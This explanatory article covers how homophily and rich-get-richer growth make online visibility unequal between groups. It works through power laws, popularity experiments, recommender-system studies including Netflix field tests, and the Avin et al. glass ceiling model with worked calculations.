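# How homophily and rich-get-richer growth make visibility online unequal

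## What are homophily, rich-get-richer growth and visibility?

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with members of their own group more often than they would by chance. In rich-get-richer growth, also called preferential attachment or cumulative advantage, an account, web page or chat group that already has many connections is more likely to gain the next one. Visibility is the attention that a person or item can get. Together, homophily and rich-get-richer growth can make visibility very unequal between groups, even when nobody intends it.

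Suppose that seven in ten designers who post their work on a website belong to one group and three in ten to another. The two groups' work is of comparable quality, and no rule of the site mentions either group. If people mostly follow others like themselves, and mostly come across designers who already have many followers, the ten most followed designers may include only one from the smaller group, or none, when a proportional share would be about three.

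Dribbble, an online community for designers, somewhat fits this pattern. According to *Why Do Men Get More Attention?* (2017), men there received more views, likes and responses on average than women, and only men reached the very highest levels of success. Men also posted new work more often until shortly before the study, which complicates the comparison. The gap also varies by site. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) reports that men dominate reach and views among science communicators on YouTube, while the audience on TikTok divides more evenly.

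### Nodes, links and degree

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. A node may be a person, an account or an item, and its degree is the number of links it has. Friendship is an undirected link because it counts for both friends. Following is a directed link from the follower to the followed account, so each account has an in-degree, the number of its followers, and an out-degree, the number of accounts it follows. Only the in-degree indicates the size of its audience. In a network of people and chat groups, each link joins a person to a group, and a group's degree is its number of members.

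Degree is the usual measure of visibility, but researchers use it in different ways. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, describe visibility as the attention a group gets compared with what its prevalence or intrinsic value would lead one to expect. They admit that this expectation is debatable, and they use a group's average degree in their own model. They define a minority as the smaller group, whatever its power. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, instead rank all the nodes and compute the minority's share of the top 5 percent, the top 10 percent and so on. If the minority makes up 20 percent of the network but 8 percent of the top 10 percent, the ranking under-represents it there.

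### Power laws

In large networks, the number of links a node has, called its degree, varies far more than adult height, which clusters around an average. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert examined film actors who had appeared together, pages on the web and citations between scientific papers. In each case, most nodes had few links and a handful had enormous numbers. If links were placed at random, the chance of a node having a very high degree would shrink exponentially, and such nodes would be practically absent.

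They found that the number of nodes with degree k follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^γ. The exponent γ was about 2.3 for the actors, 2.1 for the web and 3 for citations. A larger exponent means fewer very popular nodes.

Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal at high degrees. Suppose two groups each have a million nodes with 10 or more links, and the exponent is 2.9 in the first group and 3.2 in the second. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) explains that the number of nodes with *at least* k links falls with the exponent minus 1, so the two counts fall as 1/k^1.9 and 1/k^2.2.

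| Links | First group (exponent 2.9) | Second group (exponent 3.2) | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100 or more | about 12,600 | about 6,300 | 33% |
| 1,000 or more | about 158 | about 40 | 20% |

As long as the power law holds, the ratio of second-group to first-group members halves with every tenfold rise in degree.

*Chasm in Hegemony* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports differences of this kind between real groups. On QQ, a Chinese messaging service, women made up 42.5 percent of users. The exponent for group size was 4.00 among chat groups with more than that share of women and 3.51 among those with less. Among political WhatsApp groups in India, it was 2.67 for groups opposed to the ruling party, the BJP, and 2.48 for groups that supported it. These figures call for some caution because Perc advises that a power law should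 hold over at least two or three factors of ten before anyone relies on it, and Zhang and colleagues analysed only QQ groups of at most 100 members and WhatsApp groups of roughly 50 to 165.

### The rich-get-richer rule

Barabási and Albert also proposed a rule that generates a power law. The network grows one node at a time, and each new node makes a fixed number of links. The chance that a link goes to an existing node is that node's degree divided by the sum of all degrees.

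Suppose a network has five nodes, with A linked to B, C and D, and B also linked to E. The degrees are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. If a newcomer, F, makes one link with probability proportional to degree, it will choose A with probability 3/8 (37.5 percent), B with probability 2/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. If F chose at random, ignoring degree, every node would have a chance of 1/5. Early luck affects later growth. If F picks A, the degrees add up to 10, A's chance with the next newcomer rises to 4/10, and B's falls to 2/10 although B has kept both its links. If F picks C instead, C ties with B, and A's chance falls to 3/10.

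In a large network, luck partly averages out, and a node's degree, or number of links, depends largely on when it arrived. Suppose each new node makes m links. After t steps there are about mt links, and since every link has two ends, the degrees sum to about 2mt. The next step adds m links, so a node of degree k gains on average m × k/(2mt), which is k/(2t). Solving this growth equation gives k = m√(t/s), where s is the step at which the node arrived. With m = 5, a node that arrived at step 100 has about 50 links by step 10,000, and one that arrived at step 2,500 has about 10.

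A node has more than k links only if it arrived before step m²t/k². Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so the fraction with more than k links is m²/k², and differentiating gives 2m²/k³ for the fraction with k links. This is a power law with exponent 3, whatever the value of m. Barabási and Albert's simulations gave an exponent of 2.9 ± 0.1. When they let newcomers choose among all nodes with equal chance, the number of nodes with k links fell exponentially as k grew, instead of following a power law.

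According to Perc's review, rich-get-richer growth produces a power law only if a node's chance of gaining a new link rises in strict proportion to its degree. If the chance rises more slowly, the largest nodes stay smaller, and if it rises faster, a single node eventually links to nearly all the others.

Newcomers can favor well-connected nodes without knowing everybody's degree. Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, argues that preferential attachment is only what simple local rules look like at large scale. One such rule is to pick a node at random and then link to one of its neighbors. Meeting people through acquaintances in this way favors the well connected. In the five-node network, for example, someone who starts at a random node and moves to a random neighbor ends up at A half the time, because A is the only neighbor of C and of D and one of the two neighbors of B.

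The idea of rich-get-richer growth is older than network science. In the 1920s, the statistician Udny Yule used a model of this type for the number of species in a genus. In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) noticed similarly lopsided distributions in the frequency of words and the number of papers per scientist, and conjectured that a similar probability mechanism lay behind them. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the social version its best-known name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, he described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, especially when they publish together or make the same discovery independently. The name comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more, and those who have not lose even what they have.

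In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price set out a model in which success raises the chance of further success and failure does not lower it. In the simplest version, each of 1,000 people has an urn with one red and one black ball, and draws until a black ball comes up. Each red ball drawn counts as a success and goes back into the urn with another red one. On average, 500 players never score, 100 score nine times or more, and 10 score 99 times or more, although all the urns were identical at the start. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes Price as apparently the first to apply cumulative advantage to the growth of a network, and credits Barabási and Albert with the term preferential attachment.

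Preferential attachment is only one of many processes that produce power laws, as Perc points out. But the model's success has encouraged people to treat a power law as evidence of preferential attachment, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) remarks that they often do. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on popularity and from records over time, which show whether nodes with more links gain new ones faster.

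### Homophily

Unlike anything described so far, homophily distinguishes one group from another. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines it as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar people, and cites a 1954 study of friendship by Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld as the classic source. According to the review, race and ethnicity create the strongest divides in personal networks in the United States. In one national sample, only 8 percent of adults with at least two confidants named somebody of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing expected if people chose confidants at random.

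The simplest test for homophily compares the number of mixed links, which join a minority member to a majority member, with the number expected by chance. If the minority's share of the population is r and links ignore group, the first end of a link is in the minority and the second in the majority with probability r(1 − r). The reverse is equally likely, so a fraction 2r(1 − r) of all links should be mixed. For a minority of 30 percent this is 42 percent, so a network where only 25 percent of links are mixed shows homophily. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to pairs of people who shared a chat group. By chance, 48.9 percent of pairs would be mixed by gender on QQ and 38.1 percent by party on WhatsApp. Both actual figures were significantly lower.

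A shortage of mixed links is not enough to show what people prefer. McPherson and colleagues distinguish baseline homophily, which results from who is available to meet, from inbreeding homophily, which is any homophily beyond that baseline. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, similarly distinguish choice homophily (the preference) from outcome homophily (the observed mix). In their model, a newcomer gives each member of the same group a weight h and each member of the other group a weight 1 − h, so h = 0.5 means indifference. Suppose the minority is 20 percent of the population and everyone has the same preference, h = 0.7. A minority newcomer then links within the group with probability (0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37 percent, compared with about 90 percent for a majority newcomer. Judged by their links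 alone, minority members would seem to prefer outsiders, even though they prefer their own group as strongly as majority members do.

Differences in activity cause a subtler error. Suppose people form links without regard to group, but each member of a 20 percent minority has half as many links as each member of the majority. The minority then holds only a ninth of all link ends, and chance would make about 20 percent of links mixed. The simple test uses head counts, which give an expected share of 32 percent, so the result looks like homophily when there is none. This is a problem for research on unequal visibility, which often investigates whether the groups differ in degree. Sajjadi and colleagues avoid the error by counting link ends instead of people and estimating the value of h that best fits the observed number of mixed links. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex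 Networks*, list more than a dozen other measures and warn that the simplest, the fraction of links within groups, depends heavily on group size.

McPherson and colleagues stress that even inbreeding homophily has causes besides preference. Schools, workplaces and clubs bring similar people together, and people who share one trait often share others.

### The top, the lower range and the average

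Writers on popularity use "tail" in two opposite senses. In business writing, the few bestsellers are the head of the distribution and the many niche products are its long tail. In mathematics, the tail is the far end where degrees are highest, and the bulk is the rest. Zhang and colleagues follow the mathematical sense when they write of the "tail of most popular nodes", while Espín-Noboa and colleagues place low-ranked nodes "at the tail of the rank". To avoid confusion, the few most popular nodes can be called *the top*, and the many nodes with little or moderate popularity *the lower range*.

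A group can be underrepresented at the top without having a lower average. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) therefore distinguishes an average glass ceiling from a "tail" glass ceiling, using "tail" in the mathematical sense. For example, a majority might have ten accounts, nine with 20 followers and one with 320, for an average of 50. A second group of ten accounts with 50 followers each would have the same average but nobody at the top. If nine of its members had 5 followers and the tenth had 320, the group would have a lower average, 36.5, but as many top accounts as the majority. If all ten had 15 followers, the group would be behind both on average and at the top.

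*Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of lists of recommended accounts on the social network Bluesky, summarizes earlier work on Twitter by Nilizadeh and colleagues, who measured visibility by followers, list memberships and retweets. They found that the association between perceived gender and visibility varied with popularity, which a single average over all users would have hidden. Among the most visible accounts, users perceived as women were at a disadvantage.

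## Does popularity online feed on itself?

Experiments suggest that popularity online attracts more popularity. People are more likely to download a song, praise a comment or fund a project if others seem to have done so already. But the advantage is often moderate and can level off, and quality still matters.

Popularity can be lopsided without feeding on itself, because differences in quality can also make it so. If nearly all listeners can tell that one song is slightly better than another, and each downloads only one, the better song will get nearly all the downloads, even if nobody knows what anybody else chose. Records over time are also ambiguous, since a comment with a high score in the morning may gain more votes in the afternoon because readers follow the score or because it is a good comment. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen items a head start,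 or by letting the same items compete several times from the same starting point.

### The Music Lab experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) took the second approach. The researchers set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads, so the eight worlds were like reruns of the same history.

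The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first time, each person saw the songs in a random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song first.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average difference in market share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets everything. For four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the downloads, it is 0.25. For shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent, it is about 0.54.

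In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Inequality was greater in the second experiment, where popular songs came first. Some of this increase may come from the high position itself attracting clicks, rather than from people trusting the taste of others. The participants also differed, with 36 percent female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second, but Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, stayed fairly stable as more people arrived, and the researchers think that more participants would probably not have changed the result substantially.

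Better songs still did better on average in the eight worlds, where quality was measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share, so even a good song needed some luck to become a huge hit.

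In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity on a similar site with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Random votes, donations and awards

The Music Lab was an artificial market, but *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a working news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some comments an initial up-vote and others a down-vote, and used the rest for comparison.

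Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that a fake early up-vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by 25 percent. A fake early down-vote had no such lasting effect, because some users followed it and others corrected it, and these reactions canceled out.

A higher score might attract more voters, or different voters, without changing anyone's opinion. Taylor and his colleagues could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found that both kinds of manipulation brought in more votes, but found little evidence that either attracted a different type of voter. Within groups of similar users, the share of up-votes changed, which suggests that opinions changed too.

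Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues (2014) ran experiments on four websites to test the effects of random early success. The sociologist Kieran Healy describes the experiments in *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014).

| Site | Random early success | Later success |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | Others funded 70% of these projects, compared with 39% of the rest |
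| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating for some of 305 new reviews | 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 |
| Wikipedia | An award for some of 521 highly productive editors | Noticeably more awards from other editors after a month |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures for 100 of 200 new petitions | A weaker effect in the same direction |

The researchers gave head starts at random, so the resulting gaps did not reflect merit. On Kickstarter, projects with a head start received 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the others. The gap on each site lasted until the end of the study.

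A larger head start did not bring a proportionally larger benefit. In another Kickstarter experiment, some projects got nothing, some got 1 percent of their goal from one donor, and some got 4 percent from four donors. Of the projects that got nothing, 32 percent later received funding, compared with 74 percent of those given one donor and 87 percent of those given four. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

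These figures allow a rough comparison with the rich-get-richer rule, under which a project with four donors should attract new ones four times as fast as a project with one. If donations arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of receiving none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. The shares without later funding were 68, 26 and 13 percent, which give λ values of about 0.39, 1.35 and 2.04. The first donor multiplied the rate of new donations by about 3.5, but going from one donor to four raised it only by about half. Given such diminishing returns, van de Rijt and his colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce extreme inequality among people or projects of equal quality.

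The evidence from petitions is weaker. The 2014 study found no statistically significant effect on the rate of signing, perhaps because 200 very different petitions were too few. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore posted 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways, and varied the number of initial signatures more widely (*Success breeds success in collective political behavior*). More initial signatures led to more later ones, but the effect was small. How strongly popularity feeds on itself seems to depend on what people are choosing.

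### When popularity is a guide to quality

Bestseller lists and trending pages use popularity as a proxy for quality. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to find out when this works.

Each item in the model has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and people choose one item at a time. With probability 1 − β, they choose an item in proportion to its quality, so an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one of quality 0.4. With probability β, they choose an item in proportion to 1/r^α, where r is its popularity rank.

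The exponent α represents the effort of looking further down the list. With three items and α = 0, each is equally likely to be the popularity-based choice. With α = 1, their chances are 55, 27 and 18 percent. With α = 3, they are 86, 11 and 3 percent, so people rarely look beyond the top item.

If people choose only by quality, each item's share of choices is proportional to its quality q. The average quality of what they choose is then ∫q² dq / ∫q dq, with q running from 0 to 1, which is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. If people choose only by popularity, quality has no influence, so the average is 1/2.

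A mixture of the two can give a better result than either alone. When Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated 100 million choices among 1,000 items, some reliance on popularity improved the result if α was about 1, and the best value of β was then about 0.3. At much lower or higher values of α, people did best by ignoring popularity.

Choosing items in proportion to their quality is not very selective, because mediocre items still get many choices. A popularity ranking that partly reflects quality can direct more attention to the better items. But if people explore almost everything, their popularity-based choices are nearly random and add only noise. If they look only at the first few items, those that were lucky early on can settle at the top before better items have had a chance.

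Even where relying on popularity raised average quality, it made the popularity ranking match the quality ranking less closely. Some good items ended up too low and some poor ones too high, although this effect was small for moderate β. The model also assumes that everyone agrees about quality, but tastes differ, which is why many websites personalize their recommendations.

### Recommendation algorithms

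Recommendation systems learn from what people have clicked, bought or watched, and popular items dominate those records. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) defines popularity bias as a tendency to focus on items that are already popular. For example, a list of products that customers frequently buy together can favor popular products because they appear in more of the combinations. This bias can create a loop in which a system recommends popular items, more people choose them, and their choices become data for the next recommendations. Personalized recommendations could also spread attention more widely by matching people with less-known items that suit them.

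Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that it is often sensible to recommend popular items to new users, about whom the system knows little. Some researchers therefore speak of bias only when a system recommends popular items more than their popularity justifies.

Field tests are very rare among the 123 papers in the survey. In one large test at a North American retailer, recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, and the overall diversity of sales fell. A niche seller could therefore gain customers and still lose market share.

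Changing the algorithm can have the opposite effect. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Jia Liu and a colleague studied Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. When it opened in 2011, Zhihu recommended topics similar to those that users already liked. In 2012 it switched to recommendations based on the activity of users' followers and the people they followed. After the switch, users' interests became less concentrated, and popular topics gained significantly fewer subscribers than unpopular ones.

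This was a quasi-experiment because the researchers used a change the company had made for its own reasons instead of assigning users at random. Other changes on the young site may have contributed to the result. The new system also disadvantaged newcomers, who had few connections and therefore little visibility.

The largest recent experiment, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), compared two versions of Netflix's recommendation system among about 8.6 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the version from the start of the experiment, while the other received every improvement Netflix made. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the company designed none of the improvements to promote titles of a particular popularity.

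The improved system moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5 percent of titles. Most of the gain went to the next 45 percent, and the share of the least popular half barely changed. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is 0.25 for four equally popular titles, and 0.52 if one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. The index fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations but only 1.2 percent for viewing. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent, so the system was not simply showing people less popular titles they did not want.

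Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it cannot tell what a person would like best. Suppose a hit is the best match for 50 percent of viewers, a moderately popular title for 40 percent and a niche title for 10 percent. If the system identifies 60 percent of the second group and 20 percent of the third, it recommends moderately popular titles to 24 percent of all viewers, niche titles to 2 percent and hits to the other 74 percent. If better technology raises these rates to 70 and 25 percent, moderately popular titles rise to 28 percent and niche titles to 2.5 percent, while hits fall to 69.5 percent. Moderately popular titles gain most because many people want them and there is enough data to find those people. Hits still get far more than the 50 percent they would get with perfect matching.

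The experiment compared a good recommendation system with a slightly better one, so it did not measure what would happen without recommendations. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated the effects of larger changes to the recommendation system. They fitted a statistical model to the choices two million US Netflix users made among about 7,000 titles, then used it to simulate three simpler systems. One was matrix factorization, an older technique that infers tastes from patterns in what people watch.

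| Replacement for the 2025 system | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Recommending the same hits to everyone would make viewing much more concentrated, whereas under the current system viewing is almost as diverse as random recommendations would make it. The difference shows up in the HHI, which gives most weight to the biggest titles, but hardly changes the Gini coefficient, which compares titles across the whole catalog. A recommendation system can therefore greatly change the share of viewing that goes to the biggest titles while leaving overall inequality about the same.

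Zielnicki and colleagues also found that moderately popular titles gained most from careful targeting. The Netflix results and the retailer's experience together suggest that whether recommendations concentrate attention depends on how well they match individual tastes and on what they replace.

### A simulated social network

On social media, people choose whom to follow as well as what to read. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts. The platform favored heavily reposted posts when choosing the second five.

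Attention became very concentrated. Averaged over five runs, the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top tenth of users had about 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg present this as evidence that a platform can produce such inequality even without complex recommendation algorithms, but a simple popularity-based recommender chose half of each feed. When they replaced those five posts with recent ones in chronological order, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. The most followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, while the mean across all users stayed at 6.9. Popularity-based selection therefore caused much of the concentration.

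It was not responsible for all of the inequality in followers. If the 500 users had made the same number of follows at random, the Gini coefficient for followers would have been only about 0.2. Some users may have had more appealing posts or profiles, and reposts could still bring a popular post to new readers.

Hiding the numbers of followers and reposts on the simulated platform had little effect on inequality. The platform still showed users popular posts more often, so this result doesn't contradict the Music Lab, where visible download counts made success more unequal.

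The main results came from GPT-4o-mini, and two other language models produced the same general patterns, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model. Language models may still respond to posts and profiles differently from people. The simulation is better evidence of how a popularity-based feed can concentrate attention than of how much it does so on a real platform.

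## How do the two forces together keep a minority from the top?

When newcomers favor well-connected nodes and slightly favor their own group, minority members gain links more slowly than majority members. The gap widens with time, so it is greatest among the oldest and best-connected nodes. Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, using a model in which both groups follow the same rules and no node is better than any other.

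### The model

The model adds a minority and homophily to Barabási and Albert's rich-get-richer rule. Every node is red or blue, and red is the minority. The network grows by one node and one link at a time:

1. A newcomer arrives. It is red with probability r, which is below one half, and blue with probability 1 − r.
2. The newcomer picks an existing node with probability proportional to that node's degree.
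3. If the two have the same color, they link. If their colors differ, they link with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho).
4. If they do not link, the newcomer goes back to step 2 and picks again, until it has made a link.

A lower ρ means stronger homophily. At ρ = 1 color makes no difference, and at ρ = 0 newcomers link only to their own color. At ρ = 0.7, a newcomer turns down three in ten of the other-color nodes it picks.

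Avin and colleagues illustrate the model with doctoral students who each choose one supervisor. Homophily doesn't disadvantage the students, since they all find a supervisor, but it does affect the professors. If most students are men, a female professor who misses out on some fraction of the men loses more students than a male professor who misses out on the same fraction of the women.

Suppose that r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, and that red nodes currently have 30 percent of all link ends, matching their share of nodes. A red newcomer picks a red node with probability 0.30 and links to it. It picks a blue node with probability 0.70 but links to it only seven times in ten, so a pick leads to a blue link with probability 0.49. Otherwise, with probability 0.21, it picks again. It therefore ends up linking to a red node with probability 0.30/0.79, or 38 percent. A blue newcomer does so with probability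 0.21/0.91, or 23 percent. Since 30 percent of newcomers are red, red nodes attract 0.3 × 38 + 0.7 × 23, or about 27.5 percent of new links.

That is only slightly less than 30 percent, but the rich-get-richer rule adds to the loss. Newcomers pick nodes by degree, so once red nodes have a smaller share of the link ends, later newcomers pick them less often. The red share keeps falling until it reaches a stable level.

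### The minority's share of all links

Let α be the red share of all link ends. Each step adds two link ends, one belonging to the newcomer and one to the node it chose. The newcomer's end is red with probability r. The other end is red with probability α/(α + ρ(1 − α)) if the newcomer is red, and ρα/(ρα + 1 − α) if the newcomer is blue. The share is stable when the expected number of new red ends per step is exactly 2α. Its long-run value α* therefore satisfies

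2α* = r + r × α*/(α* + ρ(1 − α*)) + (1 − r) × ρα*/(ρα* + 1 − α*).

For r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the solution is α* ≈ 0.277. As a check, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.354 + 0.7 × 0.212, which is 0.554, or twice 0.277.

Avin and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and that α* is below r whenever there is a minority and partial homophily (0 < ρ < 1). They treated the network as an urn with one ball for each link end, colored like the node it belongs to. The share of red balls tends to fall when it is above α* and rise when it is below, so it approaches α* from any starting point. A group that forms the majority of newcomers will therefore eventually hold the highest positions, even if all the network's founders belong to the other group.

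Avin and colleagues call this result *power inequality*, where a node's power is its degree. A growing network has power inequality if the ratio of the minority's average degree to the majority's tends to a limit below 1. In the example, red nodes average 2α*/r links, or 1.85, and blue nodes average 2(1 − α*)/(1 − r), or 2.07. The ratio is 0.89, so the average red node has about 11 percent fewer links than the average blue node.

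### Why the gap is larger at the top

The averages differ only modestly because most nodes are recent and have only one or two links. What happens at the top depends on how fast individual nodes gain links.

After t steps, a node with k links gains another in the next step with probability of about C × k/t. The growth constant C is the same for all nodes of one color. It follows from the red share. Together, red nodes have about 2α*t link ends, so newcomers choose them 2α* × C(R) times per step on average. But red ends increase by 2α* per step in total, and red newcomers bring r of these themselves. So 2α* × C(R) = 2α* − r, which gives

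C(R) = 1 − r/(2α*) and C(B) = 1 − (1 − r)/(2(1 − α*)).

C is the fraction of a group's link ends that came from other nodes choosing its members, rather than from its members choosing someone when they arrived. In a network without groups, C is 1/2. In the example, it is 0.459 for red nodes and 0.516 for blue nodes.

These constants are growth exponents, so a node that arrived at step s has about (t/s)^C links at step t. When C = 1/2, this is the square-root growth of Barabási and Albert's model. After a million steps, a node that arrived at step 10,000 has about 8 links if it is red and 11 if it is blue. A node that arrived at step 100 has about 68 if it is red and 116 if it is blue. The gap is much wider between the older nodes, even though newcomers have treated red nodes the same way throughout.

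As before, a node has more than k links if it arrived before step t/k^(1/C), so the fraction of nodes with more than k links is 1/k^(1/C). The fraction with exactly k links therefore follows a power law with exponent 1 + 1/C, which is 3.18 for red nodes and 2.94 for blue nodes. Because the red exponent is larger, highly popular nodes are rarer among red nodes.

For the proof, Avin and colleagues counted nodes at each degree. Let M(k) be the long-run number of red nodes with k links, divided by the number of steps. Nodes enter this category when a node with k − 1 links gains one, and leave it when they gain another themselves. Balancing the two gives M(1) = r/(1 + C) and

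M(k) = M(k − 1) × (k − 1)C/(1 + kC).

The same formulas hold for blue nodes, with 1 − r in place of r and the blue value of C. When k is large, each M(k) is smaller than the one before by a fraction of about (1 + 1/C)/k, as in a power law with exponent 1 + 1/C. Large swings in individual runs could cancel out in an average, so Avin and colleagues also proved that large deviations of the red share from α* become very unlikely as the network grows. Whenever there is a minority and partial homophily, the red exponent is above 3 and the blue exponent is below 3.

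Applying these formulas to the example gives the following shares for a very large network:

| Degree | Red share at exactly this degree | Red share at this degree or higher | Nodes per million at this degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 25% | 23% | about 18,100 |
| 100 | 17% | 15% | about 205 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | about 2 |

The two exponents differ by 0.24, so the ratio of red to blue nodes falls by about 43 percent with every tenfold rise in degree. The ratio keeps falling as degree increases, so the red share approaches zero.

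These are calculations from the model. Avin and colleagues also simulated a network of a million nodes with the same r and ρ, and the best-fitting exponents were 3.07 for red and 2.86 for blue. Both are lower than the calculated values, but they differ by 0.21, close to the calculated 0.24. The fits seem to be slightly low in general. In three other simulations, where both exponents should have been 3, the fitted values were between 2.89 and 3.

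### Two definitions of a glass ceiling

In any finite network, the color of the most popular node may be a matter of luck, so a definition of the glass ceiling effect has to refer to a large number of top nodes. Avin and colleagues count the red and blue nodes with at least k links, and let the threshold k rise as the network grows. There is a *tail glass ceiling* if, for some rising threshold, the number of blue nodes that meet it grows without limit while the ratio of red to blue nodes that meet it tends to zero.

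In the proof, the threshold is the number of nodes raised to the power 1/β(R), where β(R) is the red exponent. In the example, this is about 77 links in a network of a million nodes and about 680 in a network of a billion. By the formulas above, about 290 blue and 54 red nodes pass the threshold in the smaller network, a red share of 16 percent. In the larger network, about 4,300 blue and 480 red nodes pass it, so the red share falls to 10 percent even though more red nodes reach the top.

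The other definition compares the average squared degree of the two groups. Squaring gives the largest nodes the most weight, so one node with 100 links counts as much as 100 nodes with 10 links each. There is a *strong glass ceiling* if the red average divided by the blue average tends to zero. The model produces this too, because the red power-law exponent is above 3, which keeps the red average finite, and the blue exponent is below 3, which makes the blue average grow without limit. In the example, the red average approaches about 22.

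The blue average grows without bound, but very slowly. The degree of the oldest blue nodes rises roughly as n^0.516, where n is the number of nodes. The square of that degree rises as n^1.03, and dividing by n leaves n^0.03. The blue average therefore eventually rises by only about 8 percent each time the network becomes ten times larger. The theorem describes a limit that no real network would come near, so the shares in the table are more informative in practice.

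### Removing one ingredient at a time

According to Avin and colleagues, the strong glass ceiling requires a minority, homophily and rich-get-richer growth, and it disappears if homophily is complete. The links between the groups explain the effects of group size and homophily. If red newcomers give more links to blue nodes than blue newcomers give to red nodes, the red group's share of links ends up smaller than its share of nodes. The following table shows this for r = 0.3, using the equations above.

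| ρ | Links from red newcomers to blue nodes, per 100 newcomers | Links from blue newcomers to red nodes, per 100 newcomers | Red exponent | Blue exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no homophily) | 21 | 21 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 3.29 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.13 | 2.95 |
| 0 (complete segregation) | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Without homophily, about as many links go from red newcomers to blue nodes as from blue newcomers to red nodes, because there are fewer red newcomers but each is more likely to link to the other color. Partial homophily reduces the links in both directions, but it reduces the links to red nodes more. Blue newcomers mostly come across blue nodes, and they reject many of the few red ones they find. Red newcomers also reject blue nodes, but they come across so many that they often end up linking to one.

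Under complete segregation, nobody links across groups, so neither group can lose links to the other. Each color forms its own network with exponent 3, and 30 percent of the nodes are red at every degree. The minority's disadvantage is greatest at intermediate levels of homophily, when the groups mix enough for the minority to link to the majority's most popular members but get fewer links in return.

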